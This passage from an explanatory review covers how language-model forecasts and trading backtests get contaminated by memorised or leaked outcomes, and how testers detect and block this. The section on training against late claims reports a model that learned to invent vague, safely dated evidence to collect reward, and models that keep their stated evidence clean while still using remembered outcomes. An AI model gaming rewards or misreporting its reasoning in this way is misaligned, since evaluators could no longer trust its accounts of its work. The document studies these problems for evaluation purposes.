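| 0.15 | 0 | The model legitimately knew more about the earlier period |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | The model's honest forecasts were equally good in both periods |
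| 0.25 | 0.10 | The earlier questions were harder for the model, and the leak more than made up for it |

The honest score could in principle be anything from 0.15 to 1, the worst possible Brier score, so the leak could be anything from 0 to 0.85. With 100,000 questions instead of 100, the tester would know the 0.15 much more precisely, but the possible range for the leak would still be 0 to 0.85.

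Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a backtest is clean either. A model that scores 0.20 in both periods might have scored 0.26 on the earlier questions without a leak.

The range of 0 to 0.85 includes absurd cases, since an honest model could score 1 only by being certain and wrong every time. A tester might reasonably assume that the honest score was no worse than 0.25, which a model can get by always answering 50 percent. That would narrow the range to 0 to 0.10. But the assumption can be false. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.266 in ForecastGym without search results.

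A correct market price would also set a lower limit on the leak, because an honest forecaster using public information can't beat such a price on average. If the price scored 0.18 on the same questions, the leak would be at least 0.03. This limit depends on whether the price was correct, which the model's scores don't show.

The theorem formalizes the problem a tester faces when they don't know how information reached a system. For earthquakes, the best score possible without a leak is easy to estimate. If earthquakes strike in 10 percent of the places and weeks in a test, and nobody can predict which, that score is 0.09, so a system that scores 0.01 must have gained at least 0.08 from a leak. For elections and interest rates, a tester who doesn't know what the model legitimately read can't tell how much of its score came from skill and how much from a leak.

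### The value of a partial leak

A model doesn't have to remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie describe a leak as something that pulls the honest forecast part of the way towards the outcome. If h is the honest forecast, Y is the outcome (1 or 0) and w is the fraction of the distance that the forecast moves, the model's actual forecast is

(1 − w) × h + w × Y.

Subtracting Y gives the remaining error, (1 − w) × (h − Y). Let b₀ be the honest squared error, (h − Y)². The actual squared error is then (1 − w)² × b₀, so the gain from the leak is

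b₀ − (1 − w)² × b₀ = b₀ × w × (2 − w).

A model that moves its forecast halfway to the leaked outcome (w = 0.5) gets 75 percent of the full gain, because w × (2 − w) is 0.75. For example, if the honest forecast is 0.30 and the event happens, moving halfway gives a forecast of 0.65, which reduces the squared error from 0.49 to about 0.12. At w = 0.3, the model gets 51 percent of the full gain.

A slight leak on every question can therefore improve the average score more than complete knowledge of a few outcomes. A system that knows one outcome in five, and otherwise copies a correct price of $0.30, gains 0.042 on average. If it instead moves every forecast one-fifth of the way from that price towards the outcome, to 0.44 or 0.24, it gains 0.076.

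The formula also implies that leaks matter most for surprising outcomes. Suppose that in a test of 100 questions, 90 of the honest forecasts are off by 10 percentage points, a squared error of 0.01 each, and the other 10 are off by 80 points, a squared error of 0.64 each. Memorizing the 90 easy answers improves the average score by only 0.009, while memorizing the 10 surprises improves it by 0.064. So the percentage of questions that leaked is a poor guide to how much the leak improved the score.

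The formula assumes that leaked information moves the forecast towards the truth without overshooting it. This excludes misleading leaks, such as a memory of an early news report that named the wrong winner. Under this assumption, some value of w fits any single forecast, so the formula makes a testable prediction only if w is roughly the same across many questions.

A partial leak improves a forecasting score disproportionately because the score squares the errors. In a programming test, where a solution either passes or fails, a model that recalls the answer half the time gets only half the gain it would get from recalling it every time.

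### A known cutoff or a clean control model

To measure a leak, a tester needs some way to estimate the honest score before the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie suggest two.

One method compares a model's scores just before and just after its training cutoff. The model's legitimate knowledge should go out of date gradually, but its memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. If its score is 0.15 on questions from the last few weeks before the cutoff and 0.20 on questions from the first few weeks after it, gradual ageing is an unlikely explanation, and the leak near the cutoff is about 0.05. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. It assumes that nothing else, such as a sudden change in the kind of questions, would make the score jump at the cutoff. It measures the leak only near the cutoff, and the leak on older questions could be larger or smaller.

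The jump can also be too small. Few people may have written about an outcome from the last week before the cutoff by the time the training data were collected, so the model may not know it. Some events that formally resolve just after the cutoff are also practically settled before it, such as an election with a decisive lead in the polls. A model may legitimately know these outcomes, which improves its scores after the cutoff.

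The tester also has to know where the cutoff is. OLMo-2 is a language model whose training text is public and searchable. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) searched that text for statements and minutes from the US central bank's rate-setting committee. The latest they found were from 2 November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff. A tester who relied on the stated date would have looked for a jump in knowledge of these documents a year too late.

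The other method, which economists call difference-in-differences, compares the model with a control model that can't have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the tested model scores 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on questions from after it, while the control scores 0.22 and 0.25 on the same two sets. The control's score worsens by 0.03, which can't be due to a leak. If the tested model's score would have worsened by the same amount without a leak, the leak accounts for the other 0.02, and the corrected score before the cutoff is 0.17.

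The control can be better or worse overall than the model under test, but without leaks, both models' scores must change over time in the same way. A weak or very old control may have so little information about either period that its scores hardly change. The estimated leak then wrongly includes the effect of the tested model's more recent training data. In one of Zhang and Stadie's tests, the estimated leak for Qwen3.5 was 0.020 with GPT-5 as the control, but 0.055 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ended in 2021.

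The ideal control would be the same model trained without the later text. Developers can make such controls for small models. *DatedGPT* (2026) tests versions of a model with different training cutoffs on the same news headlines. In one family of models, the latest version's signal contained information about next-day stock returns that was missing from the signal of the version whose cutoff came before the headlines. But as Arunkumar and colleagues point out about a similar comparison, a later version may also have been trained on more text in total. Part of the difference may therefore be ordinary skill. For a leading model, retraining is very expensive, and a version with a cutoff before every test question would be too out of date to stand in for the original.

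### Planting a leak on purpose

Zhang and Stadie tested these methods on a leak of known size. They further trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same 95 million tokens (words or parts of words) of ordinary text, mixed with invented news articles, encyclopedia entries and analyst notes about forecasting questions. For one copy, these documents stated the outcomes. The other copy was trained on the same documents with the outcomes removed, so it gained the recent background without the answers.

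The experiment covered 988 questions that the original model did not already answer correctly with confidence. Each question was randomly assigned 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents. With no documents, the leaked copy's Brier score differed from the clean copy's by −0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. The leaked copy's advantage rose with each increase in documents, to about 0.01 with one, about 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64.

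The gains were largest on the hardest questions, as the formula predicts. With 64 documents, the leaked copy gained 0.010 on the fifth of questions that were easiest for the clean copy and 0.128 on the fifth that were hardest. But the formula overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, where the leaked copy moved only about 16 percent of the way to the outcome, compared with about half the way on the easier ones.

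The clean copy helps check whether recent background knowledge alone can cause a jump in scores. The documents without outcomes improved its Brier score by 0.036 over the original model on the topics they covered, but its scores did not jump significantly at the simulated cutoff. In this experiment, legitimate background knowledge helped the model without producing the sudden change that a leak does.

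The leaked copy's scores jumped by 0.052 at the cutoff, but its average gain on the questions with planted outcomes was only 0.024. One reason for the difference is that 83 percent of the planted outcomes were No. The leaked copy learned to shift its forecasts towards No on every question, including later ones it had no documents about. This did little harm before the cutoff, when most answers were No, but made its later forecasts worse by 0.028. A jump at the cutoff can therefore come partly from worse forecasts after it, not only from better forecasts before it.

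The planted documents were unusually concentrated and similar in style, so this side effect may be smaller in ordinary training. The main result also appears in models trained from scratch. Zhang and Stadie reanalyzed the Hubble models, whose developers had inserted benchmark questions and answers into the training data a known number of times. Accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point for questions inserted once, 21 points for those inserted 16 times and 40 points for 256 times.

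### The jump at GPT-5.5's cutoff

The methods found one clear sign of a leak in forecasting when applied to leading models. GPT-5.5's stated cutoff is December 2025. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that two related models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1, made before the outcomes were known, so these can't contain a leak. Zhang and Stadie asked GPT-5.5 the same questions afterwards. Its advantage over the archived forecasts was 0.078 larger in the 90 days before the cutoff than in the 90 days after it (95 percent confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124).

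This estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff, against 339 from after it. The archived forecasts are also an imperfect reference, because some forecasts for later questions were made closer to the event, which would make the archive look better after the cutoff and could produce a jump without any leak. But when Zhang and Stadie used only forecasts made 10 to 75 days ahead, the jump grew to 0.108. They chose this restriction after noticing the problem but before seeing the new result, and it left only 31 questions from before the cutoff.

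They also looked for jumps at dates where GPT-5.5 had no cutoff. A false cutoff of 1 April 2026 gave a significant jump of 0.030, and the largest jump across all such checks, including some on another model, was 0.048 in absolute value. The method can therefore produce moderate jumps without a real cutoff, but 0.078 and the lower end of its interval are both well above them.

A comparison with models from other companies showed a jump of only 0.034, which was not significant. Those models had cutoffs in January 2026, so they could have memorized the same outcomes from before December, which would hide part of GPT-5.5's leak. The evidence for a leak is fairly strong, but its size is uncertain. In the experiment with planted outcomes, the jump was about twice the actual gain.

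The same approach also found leaks where researchers already had evidence of them. On programming problems dated by contest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had jumps of 9.0 and 9.5 percentage points at their own cutoffs, and no significant jumps at the other dates tested. The result for Claude was weaker after adjustment for problem difficulty.

### What a null result rules out

Most of the forecasting audits found no significant leak. These null results limit how large a leak could be, but they don't show that there was none.

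A test has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a leak that is 2.8 times the standard error of the estimate, and it often misses smaller ones. For Zhang and Stadie's nine forecasting estimates without a significant positive leak, 2.8 standard errors ranged from 0.046 to 0.111. The system that knew one outcome in five gained 0.042, so each of these tests would have had a substantial chance of missing a leak of that size.

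The confidence interval shows which leak sizes a test excludes. With GPT-5 as the control, the estimate for Kimi K2.6 was −0.016, with an interval from −0.058 to 0.010. If GPT-5 was a suitable control, this is good evidence against a leak much larger than 0.010. For Qwen3.5, the interval ran from −0.063 to 0.074, so the leak could have been as large as the one in the planted experiment.

More questions would help, because these tests have an outside reference for the score expected without a leak. But even a very large test would miss some leaks. Qwen3.5's developer gives the model's cutoff only as 2026, so Zhang and Stadie divided the model's questions at July 2025. The model could have memorized outcomes from both before and after that date. If the leak was equally large in both periods, it would cancel out when their scores were compared.

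The shortage of data is worse in economics, where many outcomes arrive only once a quarter. Arunkumar and colleagues used models' readings of the central bank's statements to help forecast US economic growth over 50 quarters. Models whose training data could have included later events reduced the typical forecast error by at most a few percent compared with models whose data couldn't. The test could reliably detect only differences of about 9 to 13 percent or more, so it couldn't show whether memory helped.

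### Testing what the model remembers

Another approach is to measure a model's memory directly and check whether its forecasts are better where its memory is stronger. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) did this with Llama 3.3, which judged whether each of about 91,000 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 was good, bad or neutral for a company's share price.

Gao and colleagues originally measured memory by how familiar a headline was to the model. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. Common words get high probabilities in any text, so the measure averaged over only the 20 percent of tokens with the lowest probabilities. If even these probabilities were fairly high, the model had probably seen the headline in training, and perhaps also the news of what happened next. The model's judgements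 predicted next-day returns better for more familiar headlines. An increase in familiarity of one standard deviation strengthened the relationship between judgements and returns by more than a third of its average size.

Familiarity turns out to be a doubtful measure of memory. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard-Alpha*, tested five scores of this kind on seven models. For a given date, they asked whether the scores could identify which models had that date in their training data. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen true case above a false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The scores reached as high as 0.99, but mainly because some models give higher scores than others to everything. After adjusting for this, the AUC was between 0.487 and 0.537. (An earlier version of the same paper had reported that filtering out memorized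 forecasts greatly improved trading results. Roy and colleagues withdrew that claim after finding errors in their backtest.)

Gao and colleagues compare headlines within a single model, so differences between models can't explain their result. But Arunkumar and colleagues found a similar problem within OLMo-2, where the scores mostly reflected a document's period and type. Among documents of the same type from the same year, the scores didn't separate those in the training data from those that weren't.

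In a 2026 revision, Gao and colleagues replaced familiarity with a direct question about the outcome. For example, they asked Llama whether Kodak's shares rose or fell on 29 July 2020, with "unknown" as a third option, and gave it no headline. The memory score is the probability that the model gives to "up" and "down" together, so it runs from 0 to 1. They then estimated

next-day return = a × judgement + b × memory + c × judgement × memory,

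after adjusting for differences between companies and dates. The test depends on c, which was 0.162 and clearly significant. When the memory score was 0, a good headline rather than a neutral one went with a return 0.141 percentage points higher. When the memory score was 1, the difference was 0.303 points. A similar test, in which the model used companies' earnings calls to predict their investment spending, also found a positive effect, though a weaker one.

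This comes closer than a simple quiz to showing that the model used what it remembered. But c could be positive even if the model never used its memory, because memorable events could also be easier to forecast from their headlines. For example, Kodak's shares soared on news of a government loan to make drug ingredients. Such a dramatic event is easy to remember because it receives so much coverage, and its headline is also unusually informative to someone who doesn't know the outcome.

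Gao and colleagues repeated the test on headlines from 2024, after Llama's cutoff, and c was no longer significant. We would expect this if memory caused the earlier effect, but the memory score was almost exactly zero for all the 2024 headlines. That left too little variation to estimate c properly, so the result does little to confirm or rule out the innocent explanation.

The usual check, which compares results before and after the cutoff, can miss a leak. In the 2024 results, the model's judgements predicted returns about twice as strongly after the cutoff as before it. This check alone would have shown no sign of a leak, although the memory test suggests there was one in the earlier data.

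Even when a question gives only a date, a model's score should be compared with that of a model that hasn't seen the outcome. Arunkumar and colleagues asked models whether US economic growth in a given quarter was above or below 2 percent. A small model whose training data ended in 2011 reached an AUC of 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, which it couldn't have remembered. It seems to have benefited from general associations with dates and periods. A tester who expected a model without memories to score 0.5 could have mistaken this for a leak. Arunkumar and colleagues instead compared seven modern models with versions of the small model that had not seen the outcomes. Six scored significantly higher, which is much better evidence than a score above 0.5 that they remembered which years had strong growth.

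## Checking that outcomes cannot reach an AI system

A tester who controls what a system can read doesn't have to infer from its scores whether it saw the outcome. Trading studies often omit even basic precautions, or at least don't report them. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies of AI trading agents and found that only 50 reported splitting their data so that the test period came last. Stronger methods exist, but most of them block only some of the ways an outcome can reach the system.

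| Method | Channels it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about undecided events | All of them | Outcomes that are settled but unpublished |
| Searching a frozen archive | Search | Training data, choice of questions |
| Training only on old text | Training data | Search, choice of questions, mistakes in the test's data |
| Hiding names and dates | Part of the training data | Anything the model can recognize from the numbers |
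| Telling or training a model to ignore later events | Part of the training data | Memories that the model uses without mentioning them |
| Checking the test's software | Mistakes in how the software handles dates | Training data, wrong dates in the source |

### Questions about the future

The safest method is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. Their outcomes can't leak through a wrong training cutoff, a faulty date filter or even the choice of questions.

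But a live trading contest cannot be repeated. Wang points out that a model released next year can never trade the days on which this year's ranking is based. One run is also a poor guide to skill. In Wang's backtests, changing only the random seed shifted a model's return by 5.2 percentage points on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

Testers often compromise by using events that happened after the model's training cutoff. Li and colleagues note that this works worst for the newest models, because little has happened since their cutoffs. To compare several models on the same questions, a tester needs events from after the latest of their cutoffs. Because these events have already happened, a search tool can still find the outcomes.

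### An archive that stops at a date

In Hindcast, Ye and colleagues replaced web search with a fixed copy of public Reddit discussions. The copy covers 20 forums from January 2024 to January 2026 and contains about 18.3 million posts and comments, each with the exact time it was created. Nobody can add later facts to an old post in the copy, whereas the web pages that got past Google's date filter had been updated with later facts.

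Two checks enforce the as-of date. The database returns a post only if it was created before that date. This rule covers searches and the tools that look up a particular post, comment, thread or author. The archive also has a separate index for each month, and a search opens only the months up to the as-of date.

In the month that contains the as-of date, a post can leak through search if only one check fails, not both as Ye and colleagues write. Their claim does hold for later months. If the as-of date is 10 January, the search also opens the index that contains posts from 20 January, and only the comparison of creation times keeps them out. But this comparison is simple, and the database makes it on every request, so nothing the language model writes can switch it off.

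The archive also avoids most of the ranking problem that made a Wuhan laboratory prominent in searches of pages from before the pandemic, because it ranks posts by how close their meaning is to the query, not by how important people now find them. But later events may have affected which posts are in the archive. Ye and colleagues dropped anything with a voting score below 5. If some of those votes came after the as-of date, posts that had correctly predicted the outcome may have been more likely to be kept.

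Ordinary date filters are less reliable. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) asked language models to estimate the new salaries of athletes who had changed teams. They measured leakage as the share of a model's dated claims that came from after the as-of date. For one model, adding date-filtered web search raised this share from 8.1 to 18.2 percent, because the search returned the actual contracts. For a newer model, adding it lowered the share from 11.9 to 3.7 percent.

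A frozen archive does not remove outcomes that a model learned in training. To avoid this problem, Ye and colleagues tested only models that were older than the events.

### Models trained only on old text

A developer can keep a model from learning outcomes in training by using only text written before the as-of date. Ye and colleagues see this as a complement to their archive, which removes later text from search.

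The main problem is that a backtest with a different as-of date in each month from 2015 to 2024 would need 120 models. Some developers train one version per year instead, which would reduce this to ten, but a forecast for December might then come from a model whose training data ended the previous December. Its score would understate what an up-to-date forecaster could have done without access to the outcomes.

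The method also depends on correct dates for the training text. A page dated 2017 that somebody updated in 2023 can contaminate a model, just as it can a search. Developers usually train a model further on examples of good answers, and those examples must fall within the same date limit.

### Hiding names and dates

Hiding a company's identity makes it harder for a model to trade on what it remembers of the company's share performance. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a benchmark called KTD-FIN. AI agents trade 300 large Chinese stocks in four versions of the same market, with the stock names hidden, the dates hidden, both hidden, or neither hidden. Aliases such as "asset_0006" replace the names, and day numbers replace the dates. When an agent requests data on a hidden stock, the software translates the alias into the real name, fetches the data,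 and restores the alias before returning the result.

Hiding the names clearly changed how one model explained its trades. With real names, the model called the distiller Kweichow Moutai a "liquor leader", although the data contained only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. With names and dates hidden, it wrote only about returns, volatility and rankings. In another test, the model saw a list of stocks and its own account but no market data. It traded and lost 0.16 percent when the names were real, but kept its money in cash when they were hidden.

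Zhu and colleagues then tested whether AI models could undo the masking. They gave ten leading models 200 masked records, each covering one stock on one date, and asked for five guesses at the stock and one estimate of the date for each. The best model included the right stock among its guesses 10.2 percent of the time. No model got both the stock and the date (within seven trading days) right more than 1.5 percent of the time.

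Zhu and colleagues are somewhat generous in concluding that the masks work. The best model did six times better than chance, since five random guesses among 300 stocks would include the right one only 1.7 percent of the time. Even without identifying a single company, an agent that recognized the date as early September 2024 could profit from the 24 percent rise in Chinese shares over the next two months. A trading agent also sees each stock under the same alias throughout a run, so it has more information for identifying the stock than a single record provides.

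Wang's agents also read news, which required more masking. The software replaced company names in the headlines, hid well-known people and products, removed dates, and rescaled every share price to start at 100. In 43 pairs of runs, the runs with real names returned 1.3 percentage points more on average than the masked runs, mainly because the agents held more stock. GPT-5.6 Luna, which could recall many stock movements from 2022, forecast no better when it saw the names. Wang therefore recommends measuring a model's memory separately instead of assuming that masking removes it.

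Masking suits stocks because their price histories are still informative without a name. It would be much less useful for elections, because a question about whether Candidate A will win in Country B gives a forecaster almost no information.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Instructing a model is much easier than building a new archive or a new model, but it works poorly. Li and colleagues told models to use only knowledge from before 2023, which removed just under half of the models' advantage on older questions. The instruction removed 91 percent of the advantage on business questions but only 33 percent on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the models had read so much about elections and wars.

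A comparison with people suggests that the models' advantage on the older questions came from memory, not from those questions being easier. Human forecasts made on Metaculus in each question's first two weeks had Brier scores of 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones. The models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. Some models also openly broke the instruction. When asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100 percent and cited that year's ratification votes in the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments.

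### Training a model to ignore what it knows

TEMPO tries to turn the instruction into a habit. For each training question, the model writes several answers, each with a list of dated evidence, some reasoning and a prediction. A second language model checks whether the dates are plausible. For example, a company's full-year results can't be known before the year ends. If any of the answers contains a claim from after the as-of date, each answer earns a reward of about

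e^(−0.5n),

where n is its number of late claims. An answer with none earns 1, and an answer with one earns 0.61. Accuracy counts only when all the answers in the group are free of late claims. Zhang and Stadie separated the two goals because a model rewarded for both at once could accept a small leak in return for a better prediction.

They tested two models on ranking stocks, estimating athletes' salaries and predicting court decisions. When the models were only instructed to respect the as-of date, between 2.1 and 12.7 percent of their dated claims came from after it. Training reduced this to between 0.6 and 3.7 percent. Checking and rewriting each finished answer instead led to less leakage in five of the six comparisons, but it requires extra work for every forecast.

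These figures show what the models wrote, which may differ from what they used. The measure counts only the evidence a model lists, and it treats undated claims as clean. Li and colleagues found that models could keep almost all their explanations free of later facts and still forecast as though they remembered the outcomes. TEMPO could encourage this, because once the listed evidence is clean, training rewards the model for correct predictions, including those of outcomes it remembers. Within 50 training steps, a model trained with an early version had learned to invent vague evidence with safe dates. The final version rewards longer reasoning and more evidence, but a model can provide both without relying on what it cites.

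Zhang and Stadie argue that the trained models were forecasting, because they scored better on older events than the untrained models scored on events after the training cutoff. On the stock task, where random rankings score 0.5 on average, one trained model scored 0.625 on the older events and its untrained version scored 0.476 on the later ones. But a trained model that used its memory of the older events would also have scored better. A more informative test would give the trained model the later events. If its score fell to about 0.5, the 0.625 probably came from memory.

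### Planting leaks to test the check

Wang's benchmark checks the backtesting software for leaks. The software saves every prompt the agent received and every reply it gave. The check makes three copies of the market and, in each, picks a cut day and replaces all later prices and headlines with random ones. It then replays the agent's saved replies in each copy and compares the prompts up to the cut day with the originals. If even one character differs, information from after the cut day must have reached the agent early.

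To find out whether this check works, Wang deliberately added four leaks to the software, one at a time:

- headlines from the evening after the close, matched by date alone;
- each stock's return on the next trading day;
- headlines that appeared four hours too early;
- some headlines that appeared three days too early.

Wang tried each leak on four recorded runs from each of 2020, 2022 and 2026. The cut days came 30, 55 and 80 percent of the way through each period. The check detected every leak in 2020 and 2022, but in 2026 it detected only the headlines that were three days early.

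The check missed the other leaks because the agents traded only at every fifth close. Suppose an agent trades on Fridays, the cut day is a Wednesday, and the software wrongly shows the agent the next trading day's return. The prompt on the Friday before the cut contains Monday's return, which is the same in the original and the copy because Monday also comes before the cut. The check doesn't compare the following Friday's prompt, because it comes after the cut. If the cut day were a Friday, that day's prompt would contain a return from after the cut, and the random replacement would expose the leak.

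In 2026, none of the three cut days fell on a day when the agents made decisions. This would happen about half the time if each cut day had a one in five chance of being a decision day (0.8³ = 0.51). When Wang moved the cuts to the nearest decision days, the check caught all 48 planted leaks and raised no false alarms on the original software.

Returns alone would not have exposed these leaks. In a separate experiment, Wang let agents see the evening's headlines before they decided. Their returns averaged 1.4 percentage points lower than those of agents without the leak, though the difference could have been due to chance.

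Statistical tests can also miss a very large leak. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) built a strategy that deliberately used future prices and had a Sharpe ratio of 35, far above what real strategies achieve. The strategy passed two standard tests meant to detect backtests that look good only because somebody tried many strategies and reported the best. Those tests check whether profits could be due to luck, so they can miss profits that come from a leak.

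Gencay instead limits what the AI agent can do. The agent builds strategies from a fixed list of operations rather than writing code, and none of those operations uses later prices. This completely rules out one kind of leak, so there is no need to detect it. But an agent could still choose a strategy because it remembers which kind did well in the test period.

Wang's check doesn't test memory either, because it replays old replies without calling the model. It also relies on the dates in its news source. If the source dates a headline two days too early, the check treats it as old news and leaves it unchanged.

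### A definition that software can verify

Passing a test on three cut days doesn't prove that software is free of leaks. Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, defines what such a proof would have to show. Software is look-ahead-free if, for every decision time t and every two sets of data A and B,

if A and B agree on everything available by time t, the software makes the same decision at time t with both.

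No change to later data can change an earlier decision. This treats later data as secret, an idea from computer security, where a similar rule requires that secret data never affect what the public can see.

The definition depends on when information becomes available, not on the period it describes. For example, the public can't see the inflation figure for April until May. A system that uses the figure for a forecast on 1 May, before it is published, breaks the rule even though the figure is about the past.

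Fonseca proves that no program can decide for all possible software whether it meets this definition. Suppose that some software makes tomorrow's price available to today's decision only if a certain calculation finishes. Checking for the leak would then require knowing whether the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine that. A search can find a leak if there is one, but it cannot in general prove that there is none.

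The problem disappears if data become available on a fixed schedule that doesn't depend on their values. Fonseca argues that real backtests usually work this way. The checker gives every result the latest availability date among its inputs. If a forecast for 1 March combines a poll published on 20 February with a growth figure published on 30 April, the checker dates the result 30 April and rejects it. Relabelling the growth figure as January data doesn't change this, because the checker tracks where the number came from.

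Fonseca compared the checker with a test that reruns software on altered future data, using 33 examples with leaks and 20 without. The checker caught all 33 leaks, while the rerun test missed 18. It missed some because it tested the wrong dates, and others because the altered data happened not to change the decision. (Wang's check avoids the second problem by comparing prompts instead of decisions.) But the checker also rejected 15 of the 20 clean examples. For instance, it would reject a calculation that subtracts tomorrow's price from itself, although the result is always zero. Fonseca designed the examples to be difficult, so these rates are a poor guide to performance on ordinary software.

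The checker's guarantee covers only software that someone has described in Fonseca's formal language, not programs as written. It also assumes that the source's dates are correct, so a web page with an old date and new contents would pass.

The checker also cannot look inside a language model. Fonseca suggests that future work could add the model's training cutoff to the dates the checker examines. A strict version would treat a model with a 30 June cutoff as information that became available on 30 June, and reject it for every earlier as-of date. That would be safe, but it would rule out most of the backtests people want a checker for.

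### Outcomes that are settled but unpublished

The answer to a live question can already exist. For example, an AI system that works for the statistics agency might have access to the file with April's inflation figure a few days before its publication. This wouldn't be a leak in the backtesting sense, because the information exists before the as-of date, but a good forecast would still be no evidence of the system's skill.

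Fonseca's definition helps here only if the tester decides to whom the information must be available. Suppose the file arrives on 8 May, the system makes its forecast on 11 May, and the agency publishes the figure on 12 May. The forecast passes the check if the tester dates the figure 8 May, but fails if the tester uses the publication date. A tester who wants to measure forecasting skill should therefore use publication dates. Even then, the check covers only listed sources, and the tester may not know that the system can open the file.

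An earlier deadline can remove the problem for some questions. If forecasts of April's inflation are due before April ends, no finished figure exists yet. This doesn't work for a military raid or a celebrity's engagement, because the people involved may have made their plans before anyone asked the question.

For other questions, the tester can restrict the system to a fixed set of public sources and record everything it opens. The record would show whether the system had the inflation figure, but not whether the system used it. To find out, the tester could repeat the forecast with a different figure in the file. If the system's probability of high inflation falls from 95 to 10 percent when the tester lowers the figure, the system was using it. The tester would need to repeat this several times, since a model's answers vary from run to run.

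Even when access to the file is restricted, the outcome can reach the system indirectly. If an official who has seen the figure trades on it, the market price may move towards the right answer, and a system that reads the price will pick up part of what the official knows. The tester could prevent this by hiding the price, but the system would then lose one of the best public forecasts.
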